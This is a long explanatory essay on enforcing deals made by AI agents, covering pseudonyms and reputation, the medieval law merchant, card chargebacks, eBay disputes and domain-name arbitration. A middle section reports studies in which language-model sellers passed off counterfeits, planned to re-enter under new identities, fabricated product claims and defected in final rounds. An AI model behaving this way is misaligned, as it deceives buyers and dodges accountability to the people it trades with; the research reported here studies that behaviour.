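Suppose the German seller would earn $3,000 from an honest sensor order and $4,500 by shipping junk. A new name would have to cost the seller at least $1,500 to cancel the extra profit from cheating. A patient cheat could also fill a hundred small orders honestly and then cheat on a large one, so the cost of a new name has to match the largest possible gain from cheating, not the average one.

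One drawback of trading under a new name is losing the record attached to the old one. In *Tempting the Agent* (2026), an economic model of AI agent markets, re-entering under a new identity resets both the trader's score and the length of its track record. But losing a long record only hurts the trader if buyers treat newcomers worse.

Friedman and Resnick (2001) showed in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* that markets with free names have to do this. In their model, a large population of players meet at random in a prisoner's dilemma, and anyone can take a new name at any time. Cooperation survives if newcomers "pay their dues" by dealing honestly while established players sometimes cheat them. Milder versions existed on eBay, where a seller might wait for a newcomer's cheque to clear but ship immediately to a buyer with a good record. The dues serve the same purpose as E, because a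 cheat who takes a new name has to go through this again.

Honest newcomers pay them too. If a share *x* of the players leaves in each round and newcomers take their places, the average payoff falls from 1 to about 1 − *x*/(2 − *x*). At *x* = 10%, the loss is about 5%. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other arrangement does noticeably better in a large market where players occasionally make mistakes, but their proof applies only when *x* is below 30%. A company that creates an agent for one purchase and then deletes it would be far outside that range, because it would always trade as a newcomer.

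Charging traders for names avoids mistreating newcomers, but a fee large enough to deter a rich company from cheating may keep out a sole trader. Traders could instead post a bond, which they get back if they don't cheat. Friedman and Resnick pointed out that somebody has to decide when a bond is forfeited, and that many internet users distrusted central authorities. An arbitration system already has someone to make that decision, so a bond suits it better than a fee. Honest traders lose only the use of the money while it is held. However, a bond just big enough to deter cheating may be too small to cover a victim's loss.

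### Whose name should the record carry?

Friedman and Resnick's preferred solution was a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier. A trusted body would issue each person only one per market, using a cryptographic method that prevents the issuer from knowing which identifier belongs to whom. People could stay anonymous but couldn't start again with a clean record.

This is harder to arrange for software. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) explains that methods of proving that someone is a unique human, such as biometrics, don't carry over to AI agents, because an operator can copy an agent at almost no cost. It suggests several substitutes, including collateral and statements from the operator. According to Reid and colleagues, 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, belonged to about 17,000 people, an average of almost 90 each. A count of agents would therefore be a very poor measure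 of how many independent traders there were.

The record should therefore belong to the principal, which is already legally liable for the award and can't replace itself as easily as it can copy its software. A company could still escape a bad record by registering a new company, which costs no more than a few hundred dollars in many places. That cost would deter cheating on most of what agents buy today, but not on the sensor order.

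The largest experiment with public identities for agents is ERC-8004, a proposed standard for blockchain registries where anyone can register an agent and leave feedback on others. It has been live on Ethereum since January 2026. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) found that most of the registered identities were placeholders, not working agents, and that fake identities were widely used to manipulate reputations on all three blockchains it examined. *AgentValve* (2026) reports that over 98% of the feedback had neither a declared proof of payment nor a link to a task. The median fee for submitting feedback on Ethereum was 5.5 cents.

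*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* recommends accepting feedback only about transactions that others can verify, and making influence more expensive when more money is at stake. A record of unpaid awards would partly meet these recommendations, because an entry appears only after someone wins a case. Someone with two accounts could still stage a dispute between them and pay the award to look reliable, so buyers should give a long list of paid awards much less weight than a single unpaid one.

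### Do AI agents respond to reputation?

The theory assumes that traders work out how cheating will hurt them later. Experiments suggest that language models often don't do this, or that they look for loopholes in the system.

In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o agents bought and sold goods whose quality only the seller knew. A seller earned $4 by honestly selling a good product and $6 by passing off a bad one as good, or 1.5 times as much (α = 1.5). With public ratings alone, about 46 of 357 sales per run were counterfeit. When questioned before they acted, all the sellers showed an intention to exploit the final round, and about 63% showed an intention to return under a new identity.

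In another version, sellers could stake $8 on a claim about quality. A buyer could pay $1 to challenge the claim, and the seller lost the stake if the challenge succeeded. Counterfeits fell to 14 of 462 sales. In the model's units, the $8 stake is an award of 2, well above the 0.5 needed for deterrence. But each version had only five runs, and the results depended on the set-up. When sellers could talk to one another and received messages about a price war, there were about 8 deceptive sales per run with the stakes and 10 without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

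Reputation can also fail because an agent doesn't connect lost sales with its own conduct. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had four models write product listings to compete with rivals. Even when the models were told to be honest, 63% to 80% of the claims they added had no basis in the product's record. "Fully waterproof" is one of the paper's examples. Complaints lowered a dishonest seller's rating and sales, but that alone barely changed what the models wrote.

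Their behaviour changed when the software added a short note after each fall in the rating. The note reminded the model to watch its reputation and sales and to reconsider what it had been doing, but didn't mention honesty. Once the software kept the note in the model's memory, fabrication fell by 57 and 62 percentage points in the two open models, by 17 points in GPT-4.1-mini and by 34 points in Gemini 2.5 Flash. A seller that wants to protect its reputation could add such a note itself. If a seller doesn't care, it still loses sales under this scheme, which protects buyers even if the seller's agent never learns.

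In direct comparisons, reputation produced less cooperation than stronger arrangements. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, ran six models through four games similar to the prisoner's dilemma and told each to maximise its own points. With no mechanism, the agents got 7% of the way from universal cheating to full cooperation. They got between 23% and 32% of the way with reputation and changing partners, and 59% with repeated play against the same partner. They reached 70% when a mediator could act for them, and 80% with contracts that made automatic payments. In theory, each of these mechanisms could have sustained full cooperation. The lower figure for reputation came from the version that gave agents more history, including how their partners' earlier partners had behaved. That fits Almendares's point that a short record can be enough.

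*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) studied GPT-5.1 agents that sold expert services, such as repairs, to customers who couldn't judge what they needed. Over 16 rounds, letting customers recognise sellers they had used before had small and inconsistent effects on fraud. The study's design weakens this as evidence against a law merchant, because customers couldn't see how a seller had treated others and everyone knew when the market would end. In single-round markets, a rule that forced sellers to fix the customer's problem restored full participation.

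Punishment by other agents has an even weaker record. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) let agents choose between groups with and without costly sanctions, in a game where everyone gains if all contribute to a common fund. According to the summary in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026), traditional models contributed 69% to 94%, while reasoning models contributed only 27% to 63% and explicitly reasoned their way to free-riding. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), adding punishment slightly reduced contributions at every model size, and agents that contributed more were punished more. Among people, by contrast, punishment usually helps sustain contributions.

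Traders have an easier task under a law merchant than in these games. A buyer loses little by refusing to deal with someone who has an unpaid award, since that trader would probably cheat anyway. A company also doesn't have to rely on its model to refuse. Ordinary code can check the list and block the order, regardless of the model's output. None of these experiments included a judge who records unpaid awards, so they test only the traders' side of the theory.

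### Does a good record survive a model update?

A company may replace the model behind its agent several times a year and keep the agent's name and history. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) describes a design in which an agent keeps its identity, memory and code when its model changes, though the model still shapes how the agent behaves.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) measured how much that can matter by having 25 models play the prisoner's dilemma and other games. Among OpenAI's "Mini" models, the cooperation rate fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini. It rose from 8.3% to 56.8% over four generations of Google's Flash models, and stayed between 69% and 71.5% for Anthropic's four larger models.

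The fall in cooperation among OpenAI's models, from 50.3% to 1.5%, is partly due to model size, because the last figure is for the smaller GPT-5 Nano. The larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. The paper also warns that a company upgrading from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would get a model that defects 33 times more often, but according to the paper's own figures, defection roughly doubles. That is still a large change for a trading partner who relied on the old record.

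Even without an update, a good record may not predict how an agent will behave once its record stops mattering. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine of a ten-round game and never in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round. A buyer who saw only the first nine rounds would have had no warning of this difference.

Keeping the same model doesn't guarantee the same behaviour either. In a small experiment with GPT-4.1-mini, *Layered Mutability* (2026) changed an agent's description of itself, let it build up memories, and then restored the original description, but the agent didn't return to its original behaviour. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) found no earlier work that tested the opposite case by replacing the model, keeping everything else fixed, and measuring whether the agent still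 followed its rules.

An agent's past conduct is a poor guide to how it will behave after an update, unless someone has tested the new model. But a record also gives a trader something to lose, and an update doesn't change that if the record belongs to the principal, the company the agent trades for. The company still owes the award and loses customers if it doesn't pay, so it has a reason to test a new model before letting it trade. A useful registry would list the awards against a company and the date it last changed models. A buyer might then see that a seller had paid all 40 awards against it, and that 15 of them were issued in the month since its last update.

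## What does the history of the law merchant show?

Medieval merchants sometimes judged one another's disputes, and a trader with a bad reputation could lose business. But at the fairs that supporters of private law cite most often, public officials ran the courts and could seize a debtor's goods or imprison him. The best evidence that a private court can get its rulings obeyed comes from modern diamond dealers, who know one another and expect to trade for decades.

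### The traditional story

European trade grew quickly in the eleventh and twelfth centuries, and merchants who spoke different languages began to deal with one another over long distances. According to *It Takes Two Invisible Hands to Make a Market* (Benson, 2010), these merchants developed their own law. Two traders would try a new practice, others would copy it if it worked, and eventually merchants expected it of one another. By the end of the twelfth century, Benson writes, traders throughout commercial Europe seem to have accepted the same basic principles.

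In this account merchants also set up their own courts. Benson's *Law Merchant*, a short essay that recommends the example to libertarians, gives several reasons: royal courts refused to enforce contracts that charged interest, royal judges often knew nothing about trade, and merchants had to settle disputes quickly before moving on to the next fair. Nobody had to obey a merchant court, but other merchants would soon refuse to deal with a trader who broke the rules.

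Benson's best evidence for this sanction comes from the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who did business around the Mediterranean in the eleventh century. The economist Avner Greif found in their letters that when an agent in Jerusalem was accused in 1055 of embezzling from one of the traders, merchants as far away as Sicily cancelled their contracts with him. Exclusion clearly could hurt, but the Maghribis shared a religion and a background and wrote to one another constantly, so the case is weak evidence of how well exclusion worked among strangers.

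Benson's evidence on trade between strangers comes from the fairs of Champagne, in what is now north-eastern France. Each fair sold cloth first and spices later, so a merchant who had brought spices had to buy his cloth on credit. Some Genoese merchants stayed at home and left all the trading to agents. Benson is surely right that people must have trusted these promises, but that doesn't tell us whether they trusted them because of reputation or because a court could make the debtor pay.

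### Public courts at the Champagne fairs

Six fairs a year, held in four towns, made Champagne the centre of European trade for much of the thirteenth century. Milgrom and colleagues used these fairs as their example of trade without state enforcement, and their model has a judge who cannot use force. Edwards and Ogilvie (2011) re-examined the historical evidence in *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?* and found public courts everywhere.

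The counts of Champagne ran a four-tier court system. The highest court, the Jours de Troyes, heard important cases and appeals. Below it, four bailiffs judged cases involving nobles, religious houses and foreign merchants. Provosts (54 of them in 1285) judged commoners, and mayors judged villagers.

By the 1170s the counts had also appointed fair-wardens. They were the count's officials, though Milgrom and colleagues treat them as private judges, and a losing party could appeal their decisions to the count's higher courts. By the 1220s the wardens kept a court open throughout each fair, where merchants could register contracts and complain about unpaid debts. By the 1260s they could fine people, confiscate their goods and imprison them.

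Merchants could also use other courts. A charter of 1252 let foreign traders at Provins take their cases to the town's mayor. Town courts had reason to attract them because court fees were the towns' only regular income. A priory had its own court for the first seven days of the autumn fair at Provins, and the court was so busy that it usually sat until midnight on the last day. Church courts could threaten a defaulter with excommunication. Public courts therefore gave foreign merchants the choice and speed that people now associate with private arbitration.

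The counts used exclusion too. In 1242–43, Piacenzans kidnapped and robbed some Italian merchants on their way to the fairs. The count threatened to ban every merchant from Piacenza unless the victims received compensation. In the 1280s the fair wardens made a similar threat against all citizens of Artois because a toll-keeper there had imprisoned a merchant from Ypres.

Edwards and Ogilvie suggest that debtors usually paid because the courts could reach them whenever they returned to Champagne, and staying away meant giving up the best market in Europe. They don't deny that reputation also mattered. This incentive is close to the one in Milgrom and colleagues' model, where a trader pays an award to protect future business, but the Champagne debtors were avoiding arrest as well as damage to their reputations.

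Public authorities also helped to ruin the fairs. Champagne came under the French crown in 1285. On 2 January 1297, during a conflict with Flanders, royal officials arrested the Flemish merchants at the Lagny fair and sold their goods. Tax revenue from the other five fairs fell from 8,383 livres in 1296 to 3,320 in 1298–99. The merchants responded by moving to places such as Bruges, where the authorities treated them better, rather than by setting up a private system in Champagne. The episode is still a good argument for keeping commercial justice out of a hostile government's hands.

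### The abbot's court at St Ives

The fair at St Ives, in eastern England, left the fullest court records of any English fair of its time. Sachs (2002), in *The ‘Law Merchant’ and the Fair Court of St. Ives*, used the fourteen surviving annual rolls, dated between 1270 and 1324, to find out who controlled the court.

King Henry I granted the fair and its court to Ramsey Abbey in 1110. The abbot or his representatives appointed the court's officers, and the fines went into his treasury. The abbot's men seized the goods of defendants who didn't appear and jailed some defendants. Merchants helped decide cases, but unfree tenants did the same in ordinary manor courts, so Sachs sees no special merchant self-government in this.

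A case from 1293 also casts doubt on how well the courts at fairs established the truth. William of Abingdon sued William Martin for £11 on behalf of a London cloth merchant. Martin objected that the claimant had no right to represent the merchant, and the court put the case on hold. Two days later Martin produced a document in which the merchant, who lived sixty miles away, supposedly confirmed that he had been paid. The claimant called it a forgery and asked for a jury. Martin replied that nobody may challenge another person's document. The court agreed and fined the claimant.

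Sachs thinks that the document was almost certainly forged and that Martin took the risk because he knew the rule would protect him. A tribunal deciding a dispute between AI agents could make the same mistake if it accepted a signed record and refused to hear evidence about how it was produced.

St Ives was only one fair, and the major international merchants may have taken their disputes elsewhere. But if medieval fairs normally had independent merchant courts, it is odd that the best-documented English fair court belonged to an abbot.

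### Did merchants share one law?

The legal historian Emily Kadens argues that a uniform merchant law neither existed nor was needed. She points out in *The Medieval Law Merchant* (2015) that the phrase *lex mercatoria* first appears in the late thirteenth century, and only in England. It mostly referred to procedure, such as special rules of evidence in courts that heard commercial cases.

The details of shipping law varied a great deal, even though it is supposed to be the best example of a shared custom. Most maritime codes said that after a shipwreck the merchant owed freight only on the goods saved, but they disagreed about how much, so a merchant who knew only the general custom couldn't have worked out what he owed. The law of Lübeck contained two rules, one requiring half the freight and the other all of it. Under the statutes of the Hanseatic League, an association of trading towns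 in northern Europe, the merchant owed half if the ship sank in the first half of the voyage and a share based on distance if it sank later.

Foreign traders could cope with unfamiliar local laws because they often stayed for weeks or months and had local help. Innkeepers explained the local rules, passed on gossip about who was reliable, and sometimes guaranteed their guests' debts. Brokers introduced buyers to sellers and helped them negotiate. Kadens (2012), in *The Myth of the Customary Law Merchant*, adds that the most widespread parts of commercial law came from contracts and statutes, not from custom. An AI agent can look up a local rule in seconds, so the lack of a single worldwide law should be even less of a problem for AI agents than it was for these traders.

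The idea of a universal merchant law mostly dates from after the Middle Ages. English lawyers promoted it in the seventeenth century while arguing over which courts should hear commercial cases. According to the modern version, medieval merchant law was universal, customary and independent of other authorities. Dyble (2025), in *The Twentieth-Century Origins of the Medieval Lex Mercatoria Thesis*, traces the emphasis on independence from states to the jurist Clive Schmitthoff in the early 1960s. Legal scholars connected with international arbitration were then arguing that companies could have their own commercial law, and a medieval precedent was useful to them.

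Dyble also corrects the critics about Levin Goldschmidt, the nineteenth-century German scholar after whom Sachs named the theory. Goldschmidt never used the term *lex mercatoria* in his history of commercial law, and he gave Roman law and city statutes a large role.

### How Benson and Leeson reply

Benson argues that local variation in the details of merchant customs doesn't disprove the theory. He cites an earlier article by Kadens herself, which described the customs as layered, with a top layer that was similar across Europe. On his account, traders everywhere accepted principles such as freedom of contract, and one of those principles was to follow local practice.

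That is a reasonable defence, but it leaves a law merchant much more limited than the one in the traditional story. A trader who knows he must follow local practice still has to find out what it is. *Order within Law, Variety within Custom* (Kadens 2004), which Benson cites, also argues that merchant custom worked within a framework of public police power and might have failed without it.

In a later reply, *Customary commercial law, credibility, contracting, and credit in the high Middle Ages*, Benson (2017) says that many critics misunderstand customary law and rejects the claim that medieval merchants hardly ever traded on credit. He is right about credit, at least from the late twelfth century, because much of Edwards and Ogilvie's own evidence concerns unpaid debts. He also has a point about custom, since people rarely write down rules that everyone knows. But merchants did write manuals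 on prices, weights, bookkeeping and bills of exchange, and Kadens has found none that sets out a special body of sales law for long-distance traders.

In *One More Time With Feeling*, the economist Peter Leeson defends the theory more broadly, rejecting three objections: that early international trade was too small to matter, that private arbitration always depends on the state, and that the law merchant is a myth. The Champagne fairs alone are a good answer to the first. A single counterexample would refute the second, and the Maghribi letters may provide one. But they don't show that merchants who had never heard of each other could rely on the same sanction.

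The best-supported claim about the law merchant is that merchants had customs and courts sometimes respected them. English fair courts occasionally asked merchants about a commercial practice before deciding a case. This did not require a private legal system, because a judge appointed by an abbot could apply a merchants' custom.

### Making a community answer for its members

Greif explained trade between strangers differently, by what he called the community responsibility system. He accepted that medieval towns had courts with real power, but thought that local interests controlled those courts and that foreigners couldn't expect fair treatment.

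Suppose a merchant from Florence fails to pay a merchant from Ypres, and the Florentine court does nothing. The court in Ypres then seizes the goods of any Florentines it can find, and perhaps imprisons them, until someone pays. Florence can stop trading with Ypres or make its own merchant pay. If the trade is valuable enough, even a biased Florentine court has a reason to treat foreigners fairly. A lender also doesn't need to know much about a borrower, as long as he knows which town will be held responsible for the borrower's debts.

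Greif used the Champagne fairs as a leading example, but Edwards and Ogilvie think the evidence from the fairs is against him. He claimed that the fair authorities gave up jurisdiction over visiting merchants and left them to consuls from their own communities. But visiting merchants had no consuls until 1245, more than sixty years after the fairs became important. After that, only Italian and Provençal merchants appointed them, and the Flemish, who supplied much of the cloth, never did. Consuls also couldn't decide disputes between members of their own community and outsiders.

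Collective punishment did exist. After about 1260, if a debtor had left Champagne, the wardens could write to the authorities where he lived and ask them to make him pay or send him back. After at least three letters, they could threaten to ban that place's merchants from the fairs. But there is no evidence that they used such bans to enforce merchants' contracts in the previous eighty years, when the fairs were already flourishing.

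The bans also worked slowly. London stalled the wardens for seven years in the 1290s. Florence stalled them for four years, and at one point said it was too busy to deal with an unpaid debt.

In 1299–1300, the wardens asked the mayor of London to arrest a Florentine who owed 1,600 livres to a merchant from Prato. The mayor heard the Florentine's side and decided he owed nothing. The wardens then threatened to ban London's merchants from the fairs, rather than Florence's, because London's court had refused to act. This was still collective punishment, since London's merchants hadn't borrowed the money. Greif was therefore right that the threat could put pressure on a foreign court, but public officials made it, and it came too late to explain the rise of the fairs.

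A marketplace could treat the providers of AI agents in much the same way. If a user didn't pay an award, the marketplace would notify the provider of the user's agent. If the provider neither got the user to pay nor suspended the account, the marketplace would stop accepting orders from any of that provider's agents. The provider can often identify the user and shut down all of the user's agents on its service. It also can't change its name as easily as a small trader can. The London case suggests that the marketplace should punish the provider only if it fails to act after a warning, since otherwise thousands of users could lose access because one of them didn't pay.

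This scheme's weakness is that it works best against small providers. Amazon has blocked Meta's Muse for its own reasons, but few other merchants could afford to turn away the busiest shopping agent over a $19,000 debt. A large provider could ignore the letters, as Florence did. A small one might protect itself by refusing users who look risky, including honest new businesses.

### The diamond dealers' court

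The Diamond Dealers Club in New York offers a much better example of a private court. In 1992, when the club had about 2,000 members, the law professor Lisa Bernstein described how it settled disputes over stones that dealers often sold on credit and by spoken agreement.

Every member agrees to bring disputes with other members to the club, which can fine or expel anyone who goes to court first. Members elect the arbitrators from among themselves. The club keeps the case secret if the loser pays, but otherwise posts his name in the clubroom and informs diamond exchanges in other countries. Milgrom and colleagues' imaginary judge does almost the same, reporting only unpaid awards.

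Several conditions make this work, and most are missing when AI agents deal with strangers:

| Condition | Diamond dealers | AI agents dealing with strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Traders are known | The club vets its members | A trader can open a new account in minutes |
| They expect to keep trading | Many dealers spend their lives in the business, often with relatives | Some principals buy only once |
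| Exclusion is expensive | An expelled dealer loses access to the main places of trade | A banned trader can often use another marketplace |
| News of default travels | Exchanges inform one another | Institutions don't normally publish unpaid awards |
| Judges know the trade | Experienced dealers decide cases | Agents buy everything from data to sensors |
| Traders have other ties | Many belong to the same Orthodox Jewish communities | They usually have none |
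| Courts stand behind the awards | New York courts can enforce them | Courts can enforce awards, but the cost often exceeds the claim |

Even this club operates with the state's backing. A winner can ask a New York court to enforce an award, although the threat of exclusion usually makes that unnecessary. It is hard to know how well the club would work if the courts refused to help, because nobody has seen that happen.

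Bernstein thought that formally sharing information about reputations could partly replace religious and family ties as the diamond trade became more diverse. She later studied private arbitration in the American grain and cotton trades, where merchants didn't have the same communal ties. Her work suggests that private arbitration could also suit companies that regularly buy and sell the same goods. An association of marine equipment suppliers and their customers could vet its members, appoint arbitrators who understand sensors, and tell every member's purchasing agent about unpaid awards. Such an association wouldn't help a US firm and a German seller that found each other through a web search and had no plans to deal again.

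### Merchant courts and blockchains

Some scholars see blockchains as a new kind of law merchant. A blockchain is a digital record that many computers maintain together, so no single participant can easily change it. Programs on it, called smart contracts, can move digital money automatically when certain conditions are met. *The past, present, and future of polycentric legal order* (Murtazashvili, Palida and Madison, 2026) compares this arrangement with medieval merchant courts and concludes that neither was truly stateless.

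Merchant courts and smart contracts differ mainly in when they deal with a problem. A merchant court heard the parties after something had gone wrong and decided what their agreement required, while a smart contract is designed to prevent the dispute. For example, it can be written to exchange two digital tokens only once both parties have deposited them, so neither can take the other's token without handing over their own. But if a customer's program pays for data storage and the supplier never provides it, the code can't make the supplier perform, and the customer may have to go to an ordinary court.

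People sometimes have to step in even when the whole problem is on the blockchain. In 2016 an attacker exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund that ran on the Ethereum blockchain, and diverted a large part of its money. The fund's rules provided no remedy. After a public argument, most of the network adopted a changed version of the software that reversed the transfers. Murtazashvili and colleagues compare this with calling a merchant court together, but it was more like passing a law to undo one theft. No network would do that for a buyer with 500 leaking sensors.

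They also give private courts too much credit in places. They take the critics seriously and describe the English fair courts as partly governmental, but they say that merchants chose the judges at the great medieval fairs, even though the counts appointed the wardens in Champagne and the court at St Ives belonged to the abbot. Their better examples are the Italian consular courts, where merchants elected senior merchants as judges, and the courts of the Hanseatic League. Unlike a blockchain, though, the guilds and cities behind these courts could use force.

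### Who decided, and who made the loser pay?

There is good evidence that merchants acted as judges. In the thirteenth century, Flemish guilds told members trading at English fairs to take disputes with each other to a governor the guild had elected rather than to the English courts. Merchants from the leading English trading towns had similar courts. In disputes with outsiders, however, a Flemish guild could only press for a settlement.

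Exclusion could also fail against a guild's own members. In the mid-fourteenth century the Hanseatic League expelled a German merchant named Tideman Bloumeroot and forbade its members to become his partners or ship goods with him. He became a citizen of Bruges, set up as a moneychanger, and was one of the richest men in the city when he died ten years later. One case doesn't prove that boycotts were useless, but it shows that they may matter little to someone who can find other customers.

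A seller expelled from one online marketplace may be able to open a shop on another in an afternoon. The medieval evidence supports letting people who know a trade decide its disputes. But it doesn't include a clear case of strangers regularly collecting what they were owed without the support of a ruler, a city or a church court. A private court for AI agents' deals would therefore need help from public courts or from a company that already holds the money.

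## Can payment systems and platforms enforce rulings without courts?

Payment systems and platforms can enforce rulings without courts if they already control the money or account in dispute. The buyer's card issuer, a marketplace that holds the seller's takings, or the company that registered the seller's web address can carry out a decision the same day, whereas a bailiff first has to find the loser's assets. These systems handle hundreds of millions of disputes a year, most of them too small for any court. They are much better at moving money than at working out who is right, which is harder still when an AI agent made the purchase.

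### Card chargebacks

Card networks can enforce decisions on disputed payments without a court order because every company in the payment chain has agreed by contract to the network's rules. A buyer who objects to a card payment complains to the issuer, the bank that supplied the card. The issuer investigates and may credit the buyer provisionally. It sends the dispute through the card network to the acquirer, the merchant's bank, and the merchant either accepts it or answers with evidence. If the banks still disagree, Visa or Mastercard decides between them. Davis Wright Tremaine explains that the issuer usually reimburses the buyer first and then passes the loss to the acquirer, which passes it to the merchant.

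Mastercard's *What's the true cost of a chargeback for businesses?* (2025, updated June 2026) projects 286 million chargebacks worth $36.9 billion in 2026, or about $129 each. Visa processed 106 million disputes in 2025, 35% more than in 2019 (Visa, 2026). Both companies sell tools for preventing disputes, so they have a reason to stress the cost.

Buyers usually win card disputes. *Chargebacks* (2026), a Mastercard-sponsored report by the research firm Javelin, found that nine of every ten disputes ended in the consumer's favor, and that in three-quarters of disputes the consumer went to the bank without trying the merchant first. Many of those complaints were surely justified, but issuers also gain from siding with their customers, who often use a card more after winning a dispute. A fifth of issuers don't track how often each customer complains.

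The average chargeback costs a merchant $128 in fees and staff time, while the average disputed retail purchase is $84. Even a merchant with a perfect defence may therefore save money by conceding, although some of the $128 is payable either way. The losing side can still sue the other for the money afterwards, but is unlikely to for $84.

### When an authorised agent buys the wrong thing

*Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a note by the US law firm Goodwin, describes a hypothetical agent that books a connecting flight within all of its user's limits. The connection leaves her one hour to clear customs and recheck her bags. She gave the agent permission to pay, and the airline sold exactly what the agent booked.

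Who bears the loss depends heavily on how she paid. US credit card law treats a payment as authorised if the person who made it had actual, implied or apparent authority, which probably covers her agent. But it also lets a consumer dispute charges for goods or services that she didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed. Goodwin expect unhappy users to describe their agents' bad choices in those terms, and merchants to bear the loss in practice.

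Debit cards give her less protection. Under the federal rules for electronic transfers, a consumer who gives an agent her credentials has probably authorised what it does with them, even if it goes beyond her instructions. *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?*, by Klungness, Rosenthal and colleagues, treats this as unresolved for AI agents. According to Oxford Law Blogs (2026), British law also ordinarily binds a consumer who confirms a payment with a PIN or fingerprint, even if an AI system chose the goods, unless the product is defective.

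Under Visa's October 2026 rules, a cardholder answers for whatever a registered agent provider does, as if she had made the payment herself, according to *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026) by Chargeflow, which sells software for fighting chargebacks. The provider must obtain her consent, buy only within the criteria she set, and keep an order confirmation available for at least 120 days. Visa created no separate procedure for disputes about agents, so these cases go through the ordinary dispute categories. Mastercard's public transaction rules didn't mention AI agents as of spring 2026, according to FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*. Mastercard instead uses its Agent Pay programme, which issues card credentials tied to a registered agent.

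Visa's rule mainly weakens a cardholder's claim that she never authorised a payment. It can't remove a US consumer's statutory right to dispute goods that differ from what she agreed to buy. The rule is harsh on the cardholder when an agent breaks her stated criteria, because she is still responsible for the payment even though the agent's provider has broken Visa's rules. She would have to claim against the provider, whose terms probably cap what it owes.

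| How the buyer paid | What the buyer can do | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| US consumer credit card | Dispute the purchase as not accepted or not as agreed | The merchant, unless it shows that the order matched the listing and the mandate |
| US consumer debit card | Use the network's dispute categories, with weaker statutory rights | The buyer, if the seller supplied what the agent ordered |
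| Wire from a US business account | Very little, if the bank followed the agreed security procedure in good faith | The buyer |
| Digital dollars through x402 | Ask the seller for a refund | The buyer |

None of these routes makes the agent's provider pay. Under OpenAI's terms for ChatGPT Wallet, as Chargeflow summarises them, OpenAI does not decide or fund refunds and chargebacks unless the law requires it. In September, the card industry's standards body, EMVCo, published a draft framework that would store what each consumer approved, but it does not settle who is liable.

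American Express plans to cover some losses caused by agents' mistakes. According to American Express' *The next generation of commerce*, its US credit card customers will be able to claim the price, plus other reasonable direct charges, when a registered agent departs from an instruction that the customer confirmed and the agent passed on. The customer must first try to return the goods. Claims may fail if the instruction was subjective, such as "best" or "really nice". "Waterproof" would be objective enough, but if the agent left that word out of the instruction it asked the customer to confirm, the purchase would match the recorded instruction and the customer would have no claim.

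A chargeback would probably not help the firm that bought the sensors. The firm could claim that they were not as described, but the German seller would respond with the order for 500 sensors and proof that it delivered them. A bank that spends about $10 on processing a dispute won't have its staff search the agents' messages for a mention of a harbour.

### Marketplace disputes

eBay has more of the relevant facts than a bank, because it holds the listing, the messages and the delivery record. Under its Money Back Guarantee, a buyer normally has 30 days after delivery to report that an item never came or doesn't match its listing. The seller gets three business days to put things right. After that, either of them can ask eBay to decide, and eBay refunds the buyer and recovers the money from the seller's balance or payment method. The loser can appeal within eBay.

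Colin Rule, who ran eBay's dispute system until 2011, said it handled about 60 million disputes a year and closed roughly 90% of them without any work by eBay's staff. The software mostly asked each side structured questions and offered standard solutions, such as a return or partial refund. The figures are old, and a closed case doesn't necessarily mean a satisfied buyer. Rule also found that buyers who used the system later bought more, even if they lost, unless the process took more than about six weeks. If that holds for agents' purchases, most users would value a quick, roughly fair answer more than a careful one after two months.

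The system's main fault is that eBay can't inspect the goods. A dishonest buyer can report a working phone as broken and send back a different one, and an honest seller may have no way to prove it. eBay also judges the item against the listing, so it doesn't consider a private instruction that the buyer's agent ignored. If the German seller had listed its sensors as waterproof, the firm that bought them would win easily, but if the listing didn't mention water, the firm would have to rely on the seller's ordinary returns policy.

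A buyer and a seller can still sue each other after eBay has ruled. In the United States, claims against eBay itself go to arbitration unless the user has opted out.

### Domain names

The Uniform Domain-Name Dispute-Resolution Policy (UDRP) comes closest to a private court with worldwide enforcement. ICANN, the non-profit body that coordinates internet addresses, adopted it in 1999 to deal with people who registered companies' trademarks as web addresses. ICANN requires all registrars, the companies that sell names ending in .com and similar suffixes, to include the policy in their contracts, so anyone who registers such a name has agreed to it.

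A trademark owner has to prove that the domain name is identical or confusingly similar to its mark, that the holder has no legitimate interest in the name, and that the holder registered and used it in bad faith. The holder has 20 days to answer. The panel can cancel the name, transfer it or leave it with the holder, but it can't award money. If the trademark owner wins, the registrar carries out the decision after ten business days, wherever the holder lives. The registrar holds off if the holder shows within that time that it has filed a lawsuit in an agreed court, normally where the registrar or the holder is based.

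The World Intellectual Property Organization, the largest provider of panels, now receives about 6,000 cases a year. It charges $1,500 for a case with one panellist and up to five domain names. Trademark owners win the great majority of decided cases, partly because many domain holders are plainly squatting and never reply.

But the trademark owner also chooses the provider. The law professor Michael Geist found in 2001 that trademark owners won 83% of cases before one panellist and 60% before three. He also found that the providers with the best results for trademark owners attracted most of the work. Critics answered that domain holders with no defence rarely ask or pay for a bigger panel, which explains at least part of the gap. The National Arbitration Forum, one of the providers with the best results for trademark owners, gave up consumer arbitration in 2009 but still decides domain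 cases under the name Forum.

Courts consider a dispute afresh when a party asks them to. In 2000 a panel ordered the holder of barcelona.com to transfer the name to Barcelona's city council. The holder sued in the United States, and in 2003 a federal appeals court ruled that its use of the name was lawful because American trademark law doesn't protect a purely geographical name.

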